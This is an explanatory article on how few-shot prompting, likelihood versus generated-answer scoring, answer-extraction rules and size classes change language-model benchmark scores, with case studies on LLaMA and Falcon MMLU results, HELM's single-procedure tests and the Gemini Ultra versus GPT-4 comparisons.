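# How few-shot settings, answer extraction and size classes change benchmark comparisons of language models

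## How a benchmark score and a ranking are made

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions with known answers. A model's score is usually its accuracy, the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and a leaderboard ranks models by such scores. The people who run the test decide how many solved examples the model sees first and how software finds the answer in the model's text. Either choice can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models. They also decide which models to compare in the same table, which affects a model's rank but not its score.

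A harness is the software that builds each prompt (the text that goes into the model), runs the model and computes the score. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, included an example of a test question in its 2023 article *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The question comes from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 fields of knowledge, and is about how glucose enters a muscle cell. Option A, the reference answer, is through transporter proteins called GLUT4. Option B is that glucose enters only in the presence of insulin, and options C and D are an enzyme and another kind of transporter.

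The other question comes from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and appears on the *GSM8K* page of Inspect Evals, a UK government collection of test code. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. She therefore sells 9 eggs and earns $18 a day, so the reference answer is 18.

### The prompt and its solved examples

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text between one character and one word long. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To produce text, software picks a token (either the most probable one or one drawn at random, favouring probable tokens), adds it to the end and runs the model again.

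A base model has learned only to continue text, so it may well follow an exam question with another exam question. Testers therefore put solved examples before the question. A k-shot prompt has k examples, and a zero-shot prompt has none. A five-shot prompt for the glucose question contains five other questions with their options and correct letters, then the glucose question, and ends with the word "Answer:" so that the obvious continuation is a letter. Lambert's *Lecture 12*, from a course on training language models, gives five examples for MMLU and eight for GSM8K as the usual numbers for base models.

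Instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow requests, can work without the examples, and so can reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. An instruction can serve the same purpose, such as the one in the Inspect Evals prompt to work step by step and start the last line with "ANSWER:". According to Lambert, testers still mixed zero-shot and few-shot prompts in mid-2024, but by early 2025 everyone tested such models zero-shot. This slightly overstates the agreement, since Inspect Evals still puts ten solved examples into its GSM8K prompt by default.

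Models learn surprisingly little from the examples in a prompt about which answer is right. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and the scores of six language models, each used in two ways, fell by 0 to 5 points. Other changes lowered scores more. When the models had to predict the label directly, replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by 5 to 16 points compared with random labels from the right set. Examples with text from an unrelated source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups. So the examples mainly supplied the kind of task, the set of permitted labels and the form of an answer.

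Those models dated from 2019 to 2021 and were tested on classification and multiple-choice tasks, but *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for arithmetic. Solved examples seemed to help strong recent models on GSM8K until the researchers corrected the extraction rule, which decides which part of the output counts as the answer. After the correction, these models' zero-shot scores were generally as good or better. Older and weaker models such as LLaMA2-7B still gained from examples, apparently because the worked steps helped them reason. Adding examples can therefore raise one model's score by fixing its answer format and another's by helping it solve the problem, and the score alone doesn't show which happened.

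Examples can also reveal a pattern in the correct answers. *ABCD* (2026), a paper on bias in multiple-choice tests, used nonsense questions on which guessing yields 25%. With the options in random order, models scored about 25%. When the experimenters moved the correct answers to chosen positions, some models consistently reached 95% by using the labels and the examples in the five-shot prompt. The sample prompt in Lambert's lecture has such a pattern, since both solved examples have the answer (A). *La Leaderboard* (Grandury, Aula-Blasco and colleagues, 2025), a ranking for Spanish, Catalan, Basque and Galician, guards against this by generally giving a four-option task four examples, with each letter correct once.

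The order of the examples can also change the score. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same 1,000 MMLU questions with the same five examples in five different orders. Accuracy ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%, so "five-shot" is an incomplete description of a test. Five orders on one model are too few to show how large the effect usually is.

### Two ways to get an answer out of a model

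In likelihood scoring, the harness compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and takes the highest as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer. Suppose the correct answer is A, and after "Answer:" the model gives A a probability of 0.20, B 0.10, and C and D 0.05 each, with the other 0.60 spread over the rest of its vocabulary. The model earns the point because A is the most probable of the four options, although it might have written something else if it had generated text freely. Hugging Face gives the example of a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote" but which still scores, because the harness compares only the four letters.

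A harness can also score the full text of each option by adding up the logarithms of its token probabilities. Every extra token lowers the sum, so harnesses often divide it by the option's length to avoid favouring short options.

With generated-answer scoring, the model writes text, and the harness extracts an answer and compares it with the reference. This is closer to how people use models, and it is the natural method for the question about Janet's eggs, which has no options to compare. It is also often the only method available for commercial models. Open Evals' *What is model evaluation about?* notes that most services that sell access to a model do not return the probabilities. But generated-answer scoring adds a way to fail, because a model can write the correct answer in a form that the harness cannot read.

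Likelihood scoring has no such parse failures, but it assumes that the answer letter is at a particular position. Verma tested one set of weights on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways. Two methods that scored generated answers and a conventional five-shot likelihood test gave results between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth method used the letter probabilities at the first position of a chat-style reply, where this model did not reliably put its letter, and gave 21.1%, which is worse than guessing. The corresponding gap was 12.6 points for a Llama model and 1.6 for a Mistral model, so a fixed correction would not repair such scores.

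Scores on generated answers also depend on how many tokens the harness lets a model write. In Verma's test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% on GSM8K with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. Low caps especially affect reasoning models. With its reasoning mode on and a cap of 256 tokens, the same model on average used every token on reasoning and none on a final answer, and it scored 8.4%.

### Extraction and normalization

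The usual extraction tool is a regular expression, a written pattern that software searches for in text. A simple one for a four-option test is:

`answer is \(?([A-D])\)?`

The software looks for "answer is" followed by a space, an optional opening bracket, one capital letter from A to D, and an optional closing bracket. It keeps the letter. The outputs below are invented replies to the glucose question. All three give A, the correct option, as the final answer.

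| Model output | Letter extracted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GLUT4 carries glucose into the cell, so the answer is (A). | A | Read correctly, marked right |
| GLUT4 carries glucose into the cell. Option A is correct. | none | Missed, marked wrong |
| One might think the answer is B, but exercise also moves GLUT4 to the membrane. I choose A. | B | Misread, marked wrong |

Misreading can also raise a model's score. If the last reply had rejected A and chosen B, the pattern would have extracted A and marked a wrong answer correct.

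Harness designers add patterns to catch more phrasings. *ABCD* lists a pattern of this shape for MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, along with fallback patterns and a random answer for outputs that match none of them. Each addition introduces its own errors. For the egg problem, a common rule takes the last number in the text. This rule extracts the correct answer, 18, from "9 × 2 = 18", but extracts 9 from "She makes $18 a day by selling 9 eggs".

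After extracting an answer, the harness normalizes it, which means rewriting it in a standard form so that "$18", "18.0" and "18" all match the reference. Harnesses differ in how much they rewrite, and their metric names can be misleading. Open Evals found tasks labelled "exact match" that compared only the beginning or end of an answer, or that removed punctuation and standardized numbers before comparing.

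Verma measured the effect of answer extraction alone by saving one set of Qwen3-8B outputs for the 1,319 GSM8K test questions and scoring it with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in each output gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after a "####" marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule that searched for phrases such as "final answer" or a closing equation gave 54.59%, because it often picked up intermediate arithmetic. The whole spread of 35.78 points therefore came from the extraction rule.

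*xFinder* (Yu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports a wider spread between published harnesses, with Llama3-8B-Instruct scoring 80.3%, 77.0% and 2.2% on GSM8K in three of them. Harnesses can differ in their prompts and settings as well as their extraction patterns, so this comparison isolates the cause less well than Verma's. In a direct test of extraction, the regular expressions of the best harness tested extracted the answer correctly from 74.38% of outputs. Yu and colleagues were presenting a rival extraction model and had deliberately varied the outputs, so the regular expressions may do better in an ordinary test run.

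### How formatting can reverse an order

Unreadable answers would matter little for a ranking if every model lost the same share of points. Format compliance, the share of outputs that follow the requested answer format, differs between models. If compliance is independent of correctness, and the harness marks every unreadable output wrong, then

measured score = true accuracy × compliance.

In an invented example, Model A answers 85% of questions correctly and follows the format in 88% of its outputs. Model B answers 80% correctly and follows the format in 98%.

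- Model A: 0.85 × 0.88 = 0.748, a score of 74.8.
- Model B: 0.80 × 0.98 = 0.784, a score of 78.4.

Model A is 5 points more accurate but scores 3.6 points lower. It would need about 92.2% compliance to match the other model's score.

The result depends on independence, which is a strong assumption. A would score 85 if all its unreadable outputs fell on questions it got wrong anyway, and 73 if they all fell on questions it got right. For B the two extremes are 80 and 78. A model that runs out of tokens on long, difficult problems is probably nearer the higher score, since it might have failed many of those problems anyway. The scores also depend on how unreadable outputs are treated. Replacing each one with a random choice among four options raises A to 77.8 and B to 78.9, which removes most of the gap.

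Whether A deserves its lower score depends on the purpose of the test. A company that feeds model outputs into other software has good reason to penalize broken formats. Yu and colleagues argue that a test of knowledge and reasoning should not also test instruction-following, which seems right for a benchmark like MMLU.

### Telling a changed order from noise

Some reversals need no explanation beyond chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error measures how different. For an accuracy p on n independent questions it is

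√(p(1 − p)/n).

If model A's 74.8% comes from 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.748 × 0.252 / 1,000) = 0.0137, or about 1.4 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from 72.1% to 77.5%. Shorter tests have a larger standard error. At 80% accuracy, it is 3.1 points with 164 questions and 0.6 points with 5,000.

Comparing two models requires the standard error of the difference between their scores. If the scores are treated as independent, this is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. For A and B it is 1.9 points, so the interval for B's 3.6-point lead runs from about −0.1 to 7.3. The interval just includes zero, so these two scores alone would not establish that B is ahead.

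But both models answered the same questions, and the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference question by question, which cancels part of the shared variation. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.3 points and the interval becomes 1.0 to 6.2, which excludes zero. Readers cannot do this calculation from leaderboards that publish only averages.

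Scores also vary somewhat between runs when the software picks tokens at random. Lambert reports standard deviations between runs of 1.48 points on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and 0.22 points on MMLU. Lambert advises readers to treat a gap of about one point between two companies' announcements as noise.

The interval does not account for errors in extraction. A longer test would narrow the interval around model A's 74.8 but would not bring the score closer to 85. Verma scored the same saved outputs under two rules, so chance variation in the model's writing did not contribute to the difference. The last-number rule marked 33 more answers correct than the hash-sign rule.

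### From scores to ranks and size classes

Most leaderboards combine several benchmarks, and the method of combining them can change the ranking. Grandury and colleagues tested 50 models on 66 datasets and ranked them by the number of tasks on which each finished in the top ten. An instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters tied for first with its base version, at 43 tasks, and a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters came fourth, at 38. But the Qwen model is ahead of the instruction-tuned Gemma, 55.7 to 54.9, when each model's averages in the four languages are combined into a single mean.

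A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and the model uses to turn tokens into probabilities. People compare models by their number of parameters because a model with more of them generally needs more memory and more arithmetic for each token. A good score is therefore more valuable from a small model, which generally costs less to run.

For this reason, many leaderboards and reports group models into size classes, ranges of parameter counts within which they compare scores. A class limited to 10 billion parameters excludes the Qwen model, so it is no longer compared with Gemma. Developers also count parameters differently. Some leave out embedding parameters, which link tokens to vectors, and some report only active parameters, those the model uses for any one token. The memory a model needs also depends on how many bits store each parameter. The Qwen model in this ranking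 is a compressed version that stores most of its parameters in 4 bits each instead of the usual 16, so it takes up roughly as much memory as an uncompressed model with 9 billion parameters. A class defined by memory could include both models.

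## LLaMA and Falcon: three ways of scoring the same MMLU questions

MMLU, the source of the glucose question, became a benchmark that developers quoted for nearly every large language model. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 questions that university students collected by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. The subjects range from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each subject has five questions set aside as fixed examples for the prompt, and about 14,000 questions form the test. Online workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert performance at about 89.8%. Of the four sizes of GPT-3 they tested, only the largest scored clearly better than guessing, at 43.9%.

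*LLaMA* (2023), the paper that introduced Meta's family of base models, lists a five-shot MMLU score of 63.4 for the 65-billion-parameter version. The same model scored 48.8 with the software behind Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that then used MMLU as one of its four tests. The smaller Falcon-40B scored higher than that with the same software.

Users complained in the leaderboard's forum. In the thread *Why MMLU is so much lower than the results reported*, one user had run LLaMA-65B with different software and come close to the published score. Another thought the absolute scores didn't matter, because every model received the same prompt and the better models would still score higher. Hugging Face then ran eight models through three implementations of MMLU, which tested that claim.

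### Three rules for one question

A question from the forum thread, on the degree of the field extension Q(√2, √3, √18) over Q, shows how the implementations differ. The options are A. 0, B. 4, C. 2 and D. 6, and the correct answer is B. All three implementations use five-shot prompts that end with "Answer:".

- The original implementation, from the benchmark's creators, uses likelihood scoring on the four letters, so B has only to be more probable than A, C and D.
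- HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a Stanford harness, has the model generate its answer. B must be the most probable token in the whole vocabulary.
- The LM Evaluation Harness, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, used likelihood scoring on whole answers in the early version that the leaderboard ran.

Accounts differ slightly on what text the early harness scored. Hugging Face describes it as the letter plus the answer, here "B. 4", but a participant who spoke for the harness in the forum said it was "4" alone.

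The prompts also differed. The harness left out the opening line that names the subject and put the word "Choices:" above the options. The order of the five examples could also vary, but Hugging Face did not investigate this. The person who ran MMLU for the LLaMA paper said the software cut off the beginnings of some five-shot prompts because they were too long for the model, so scores also depended on the length limit. The experiment therefore did not test the scoring rule alone. But HELM's prompt also differed slightly from the original, and the scores from those two implementations never differed by more than 2.4 points.

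| Model | Original: four letters compared | HELM: letter generated | Early harness: whole answers compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0 | 47.1 | 37.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | 26.9 | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

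Contrary to one participant's expectation, the models rank differently under HELM and the harness. LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B by 63.7 to 57.1 under HELM but trails it by 48.8 to 52.7 under the harness. LLaMA-30B scores just above Falcon-40B under HELM and 7 points below it under the harness. With about 14,000 questions, the standard error of a difference between two such scores is at most 0.6 points, so chance cannot explain the reversal between LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B.

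The smallest LLaMA and Falcon models also swap places, though less decisively. LLaMA-7B leads Falcon-7B by 6.1 points under HELM but trails by 0.8 under the harness. The 0.8-point gap could be chance if the two scores are treated as independent, so it is safer to conclude only that whole-answer scoring erased LLaMA-7B's lead.

The LLaMA paper may also have mixed scoring rules. Its table gives GPT-NeoX-20B a score of 33.6, close to the 33.3 from the harness, which scores whole answers, and far from the 26.2 that Hugging Face obtained by comparing letters. The LLaMA scores in the table were based on letters. If the GPT-NeoX score was based on whole answers, the table understates LLaMA-7B's lead, which is 1.5 points there and 8.9 when both models are scored by letter.

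### Why the weakest models gained

To answer with a letter, a model must favour the correct statement and connect it to the label beside it. A base model that has not learned to make this connection gives the letters probabilities that have little to do with the question, so it scores about 25% however much its training data contained about muscle cells. Whole-answer scoring can still detect that knowledge, since the model may give "via protein transporters called GLUT4" a higher probability than the other three phrases.

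The scoring method can make a large difference. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) reports two scores for EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model scored 72.4% when the harness compared answer texts without listing the options in the prompt, and 26.5% in the MMLU style. After looking at the model's outputs, the researchers attributed the lower score to its failure to follow the format. They write that if letters had been the standard from the start, they might have blamed their training data and spent many hours on the wrong problem.

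*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for such tests, followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. For roughly the first 400 billion training tokens, the model scored at chance on MMLU with letters and above chance with answer texts. Its letter score then began to rise and finished well above its answer-text score, which had levelled off. Results were similar for 15 finished models on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions. The eight weakest were near chance with letters and above it with answer texts, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with answer texts.

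Strong models lose under whole-answer scoring because the probability of a sentence also depends on its length and wording. In an invented example, "via hexokinase" takes four tokens with a log-probability of −1.0 each, and the correct GLUT4 answer takes eight tokens at −0.8 each. The totals are −4.0 and −6.4, so the shorter, wrong option is chosen even though the correct one has more probable tokens. Dividing by the number of tokens reverses the result here, but no such correction works everywhere. *Beyond Metrics* (Pimentel, Christophe and colleagues, 2024) found that length normalization raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, and lowered them on MMLU.

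This account only partly fits the early harness, which listed the options in the prompt when it scored answer texts, whereas Gu and colleagues left them out. In *MMLU evaluation setting*, jordane95 asked Hugging Face's data team about this hybrid, and a team member replied that it generally did worse than either pure form. Pimentel and colleagues compared scoring letters with scoring whole answers for Mistral-7B and three Llama 2 models, using zero-shot prompts. Without length normalization, whole-answer scoring lowered the models' MMLU scores by 0.7 to 4.4 points and left their order unchanged. All four scored well above chance with letters, so none was likely to gain as Falcon-7B did. But LLaMA-65B had lost almost 15 points in the harness, far more than any of these models, which suggests something else was also wrong.

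### A tokenization fault and a correction

One likely contributor was a fault in how the harness tokenized the prompt and the candidate answer, which a user reported in the thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*. The user estimated that the fault put LLaMA-based models at a disadvantage of about 5 points on average, but could not explain why it affected only those models.

Token boundaries can affect scores even when the harness has no bugs. After "Answer:", the reply "B" needs a space before it. A harness can put that space in the prompt and look up the probability of "B", or it can look up the probability of a single token containing both the space and the letter. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions for 15 models. Joining the space to the letter raised every model's zero-shot MMLU score, by up to 2.5 points, and changed which model came first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen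 2.5 72B by 82.3 to 81.9 with the separate space, but Qwen led by 83.2 to 82.6 with the joined one. Both leads could be due to chance if the scores are treated as independent.

A contributor rewrote the harness's MMLU test to compare answer letters, as the original test does. The contributor reported 46.9 for LLaMA-13B, which matched the published score, and 32.2 for LLaMA-7B, which was 2.9 points below it. After the harness's maintainers accepted two sets of changes, users wrote that LLaMA scores looked normal, and one reported 63.7 for LLaMA-65B. It is unclear from the forum posts how much of the recovery came from the new scoring rule and how much from the tokenization repair. Hugging Face re-ran the leaderboard with the corrected harness, and it re-scored the leaderboard's mathematics answers during a later dispute.

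The correction made the leaderboard comparable with the LLaMA paper, but this does not by itself make comparing letters the right test. Hugging Face considered choosing the implementation with the highest average score, reasoning that it would bring out the most ability, and believed this was the original implementation. In Hugging Face's own table, however, HELM's average is slightly higher (42.6 against 42.3). Hugging Face also worried that comparing only the four letters might help weak models too much, although the three weakest models stayed near 25% with this method.

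Gu and colleagues propose scoring every model both ways and keeping the better result. Applied to Hugging Face's original and harness columns, this method puts LLaMA-65B ahead of Falcon-40B by 63.6 to 55.8 and the smallest LLaMA and Falcon models almost level, at 35.1 and 35.0. This seems the fairest reading of the 2023 dispute if the aim is to compare knowledge. But neighbouring scores may then come from different tasks, and a model that needs answer texts to score well would still fail in an application that requires a letter.

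The choice between scoring answer letters and scoring answer texts remains open for newer models. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families with zero-shot prompts. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% when scored by letters and 40.1% when scored by answer texts, but on HellaSwag they averaged 34.4% by letters and 70.8% by answer texts. Hugging Face scores its own small models on MMLU by whole answers. Its staff explained this in the thread *MMLU doesn't match on lm-evaluation-harness*, started by yixinsong, after the published figures for a model with 1.7 billion parameters again did not match the harness's results.

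### Letters behind a chat template

Developers train instruction-tuned models on conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, with special markers around each message. This adds a complication to evaluation that did not arise with the base models of 2023.

In Verma's four-way test, Qwen3-14B scored worse than guessing when the harness read letter probabilities at the start of a reply in this layout. It scored 75.8% when the harness read them after a plain five-shot prompt. When the model generated its answer in the chat template, it scored 77.2% without examples and 75.2% with five, so the template itself did not visibly lower the score. Reading letter probabilities, which had raised LLaMA-65B's score in 2023, therefore lowered this model's score by about 55 points when the answer was not at the position the harness read.

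Verma repeated the test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found smaller gaps. The planned sample was 500 questions, too few to distinguish Mistral's 1.6-point gap from zero. Verma did not isolate the cause and offers only hypotheses, such as differences in where the model puts its answer under each template and in how each tokenizer handles the answer letters. A leaderboard that used this method for all three models would mostly rank them by how well their templates suited the method.

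At least one developer uses a similar combination. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an in-house harness that presents the five MMLU examples as earlier turns of a conversation and takes the most probable next token as the answer. If that token is not one of the four letters, the harness chooses the most probable letter. The earlier turns presumably teach the model to start its answer with a letter, which would avoid the worst of the problem that Verma found. The fallback cannot solve that problem, because it still uses the probabilities at the same token position.

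### One procedure for every model

In May 2024 Stanford's HELM team published MMLU results for many models, all tested with the single procedure that Mai and Liang describe in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*. Each model saw the same five examples per subject, answered every test question in all 57 subjects and had to generate the letter of its answer. The team also published every prompt and output, so outsiders could check for parse failures.

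Mai and Liang compared their results for 25 models with the developers' own scores. Most were close, but the largest difference was 5.0 points. All eight models available only through their developers' services (five Claude models, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and PaLM 2) scored lower on HELM than their developers reported, by 3.1 points on average. The 17 models with downloadable weights scored 0.5 points higher on average, and only Mistral 7B, which scored 3.5 points lower, was more than 0.2 points below its developer's figure.

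These differences were large enough to change how models ranked. Claude 2.1 ranks above Mixtral 8x22B on the developers' scores (78.5 to 77.6) but below it on HELM (73.5 to 77.8).

The companies may have reported higher scores because they chose prompts that suited their models. Mai and Liang point out that many developers published too little about their prompts for anyone to repeat the test. But the HELM procedure may also have suited these models badly. Claude 3 tended to answer the standard prompt in full sentences, so the team added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." Claude 2 accepted only prompts in Anthropic's conversation format, so the team had to rewrite its prompts. All five Claude models still scored below Anthropic's figures, and it is unclear from the comparison how much of the shortfall came from Anthropic's prompts and how much from HELM's.

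## Gemini Ultra and GPT-4: five examples against 32 sampled answers

Google announced its Gemini models with a comparison of MMLU scores from two different procedures, five months before HELM published MMLU results from a single procedure. Google's product page listed a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra, the largest model, beside 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google labeled the GPT-4 score "5-shot" and stated in a footnote that the evaluations of earlier models used different prompting techniques. Gemini Ultra's score came from a procedure that sampled 32 answers to each question and combined them.

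The Gemini team's technical report, *Gemini* (2023), gives scores for both models under both procedures. GPT-4 leads 86.4 to 83.7 when both models get five examples, but Gemini Ultra leads 90.0 to 87.3 when both use 32 sampled answers. The product page compared Ultra's 90.0 with GPT-4's 86.4.

### How the 32-sample procedure works

Google calls the procedure uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought. For each question it has four steps:

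1. The model writes 32 answers, each with a chain of reasoning. The software draws tokens at random, so the chains differ.
2. The software counts how many chains end in each option.
3. If the share of the most common option is above a threshold, that option is the answer.
4. Otherwise the software ignores the chains and uses the greedy answer, the option the model finds most probable without writing any reasoning.

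Google set the threshold separately for each model, using validation questions outside the test. Suppose it is 60%, and 24 of the 32 chains for the glucose question end in A. That is 75%, so the final answer is A. If 14 chains end in A, 12 in B and 6 in D, the leading option has only 44%, so the final answer is the greedy one.

The shot count is the number of examples, while written reasoning and voting are separate settings. Claude 2's MMLU score in the same report, 78.5, used five examples and written reasoning but no voting. Google labels Ultra's score "CoT@32", where CoT stands for chain of thought and 32 is the number of sampled answers. Some critics mistook the 32 for the number of examples. Interconnects' *Big Tech's LLM evals are just marketing* describes the method as 32-shot learning, and *Google's Multimodal Challenger* refers to "32 examples".

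### Where the extra points came from

An appendix to the Gemini report separates voting from the fallback to the greedy answer. The table adds its figures to the five-shot scores.

| Procedure | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| One greedy answer | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Majority of 32 chains | 85.0 | 87.3 | GPT-4 by 2.3 |
| Majority of 32 chains, with greedy fallback | 90.0 | 87.3 | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

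Ultra leads only in the last row. With about 14,000 questions, chance could explain the 0.2-point gap but none of the others.

The full procedure uses the majority answer where the chains agree and the greedy answer where they do not. If the same answers underlie all three scores, voting raised Ultra's overall score by 6.0 points (84.0 to 90.0) on questions where its chains agreed and lowered it by 5.0 points, or about 700 questions, where they disagreed. For GPT-4, the gain was 3.1 points and the loss was roughly zero. Google's reason for falling back on the greedy answer was that written reasoning might do harm when a model is inconsistent, and the Ultra figures fit this. It is unclear why GPT-4 did not show a similar loss.

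GPT-4's five-shot lead over Ultra is uncertain because the two scores come from different testers. Google measured Ultra's 83.7, while GPT-4's 86.4 comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In Google's appendix, GPT-4 scores only 84.2 with greedy decoding, and HELM later measured 82.4 for one version of GPT-4 with five examples, which is below Ultra's score. The two models were probably about level when each gave a single answer without written reasoning.

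### Mixed settings in other rows

The procedure also moved Gemini Pro, the middle-sized model, ahead of some other models. Pro scored 79.1 on MMLU with eight sampled chains, just above Claude 2 and Google's older PaLM 2 (78.4). With five examples it scored 71.8, below both models and Grok 1 (73.0).

On GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, the settings vary even more:

| Model | GSM8K score | Setting |
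|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4 | majority of 32 answers |
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | five examples, written reasoning |
| Claude 2 | 88.0 | no examples |
| Gemini Pro | 86.5 | majority of 32 answers |
| Inflection-2 | 81.4 | eight examples |
| PaLM 2 | 80.0 | five examples |
| Grok 1 | 62.9 | eight examples |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1 | five examples |
| Llama 2 | 56.8 | five examples |

The text of the Gemini report states that GPT-4's 92% came from the same prompting technique as Ultra's score, but the report's own table contradicts this. Voting probably helped Ultra, but GPT-4 had a different advantage, since OpenAI had trained it on part of the GSM8K training set. Ultra's 2.4-point lead is therefore weak evidence about which model was better at arithmetic.

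On DROP, a reading comprehension test, Ultra leads GPT-4 by 82.4 to 80.9. GPT-4's score used three examples, while Ultra's used "variable shots", a description too vague for anyone to repeat the test.

A comparison can also be unfair when the shot counts are equal. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, neither Ultra nor GPT-4V (the version of GPT-4 that accepts images) was given examples. Ultra scored 62.4 by majority vote over 32 answers and 59.4 with one answer, while GPT-4V scored 56.8 with one answer. Voting more than doubled Ultra's lead. It also put Ultra ahead in business, one of the six disciplines, where GPT-4V scored 59.3 and Ultra scored 56.7 with one answer and 62.7 with voting. The Gemini report lists Ultra as ahead in five disciplines, but with single answers it led in four.

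Training data can also affect a score more than the number of examples does. On HellaSwag, with ten examples each, GPT-4 scored 95.3 and Ultra 87.8. Google then trained Ultra for another hundred steps on web extracts corresponding to the benchmark's training set, and its score with one example rose to 96.0, compared with 92.3 for GPT-4 with one example in Google's test.

*Gemini vs. GPT4*, a critique by patrickvonplaten, compared the two models only on rows with equal shot counts and found two wins each. GPT-4 won on MMLU and HellaSwag, while Ultra won by 0.3 points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 0.5 on BIG-Bench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. But the comparison left out three other rows with equal counts, two on programming and one on translation, and Ultra led in all three. The matched rows weaken Google's headline claim, but they don't show that GPT-4 was the better model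 overall.

OpenAI's GPT-4 report had compared models given different numbers of examples before Google did. On DROP, it compared GPT-4 with three examples against Google's PaLM with one, and on ARC, a science test, it compared GPT-4 with 25 examples against PaLM with eight.

### Google's case and the critics' reply

Google defended the procedure as a better test of reasoning. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), Google's chief executive and the head of its AI laboratory, wrote in *Introducing Gemini* that the procedure let the model "think more carefully before answering difficult questions" instead of relying on a first impression. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Why Are People Bashing Google Gemini if It's Better Than GPT-4?*, Jeff Dean, one of Gemini's technical leads, replied to critics that the technical report compared like with like. Ultra was still ahead of GPT-4 under the 32-sample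 procedure.

Mai and Liang objected that Google's public comparison was not controlled, because the procedure had raised Ultra's score well above its five-shot result. They are right about the announcement, and Dean's answer covers only the technical report. The report also has a weakness, because Google devised the procedure and GPT-4 leads under the simpler majority vote. A developer who tries several procedures and publicizes the one that favours its own model will tend to overstate that model's lead, even if it tests every model the same way. Nothing in the report shows that Google chose the procedure because it favoured Ultra.

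Google's claim that Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU depends entirely on the procedure that produced its score of 90.04%. The benchmark's creators estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%, and Ultra's next-best score in the appendix is 85.0%. Even the 90.04% score has a 95% interval of about 89.5% to 90.5%, which includes the expert estimate.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to write 32 chains of thought for every question, and sometimes a greedy answer as well. The score therefore describes a model plus a voting system. That may be the right thing to measure for a user who can run the extra computation, but the single-answer scores are more relevant to someone who asks once and reads the reply.

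### Microsoft's answer with GPT-4

Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied the following week with a more elaborate procedure for GPT-4. Microsoft's *Steering at the Frontier* reports an MMLU score of 90.10%, 0.06 points above Ultra's. That is a lead of about eight answers on 14,000 questions, far too small to distinguish the models.

The procedure extended Medprompt, a method that Microsoft researchers developed for medical questions in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023). Medprompt selects different solved examples for each question and includes reasoning that GPT-4 itself wrote for them. It then asks the question several times with the options in different orders and combines the answers.

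GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five such calls per question and 89.56% with 20. Microsoft reached 90.10% by adding simpler prompts and a rule that used GPT-4's confidence in the candidate answers. The rule needed token probabilities that OpenAI's public service did not return at the time, so outsiders could not repeat the test.

It is unclear how much of the rise from 86.4 came from the prompting. Microsoft's chart labels the model GPT-4-1106, a version from November 2023, but the chart's five-shot score is the one OpenAI had published that March for an earlier version. If Microsoft reused the old score, part of the gain may come from the newer model.

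Interconnects criticized Microsoft because Microsoft had no access to Gemini Ultra and could not test it with the same prompts. Interconnects made the same complaint about Google, but this is only partly fair because Google had run GPT-4 through OpenAI's public service.

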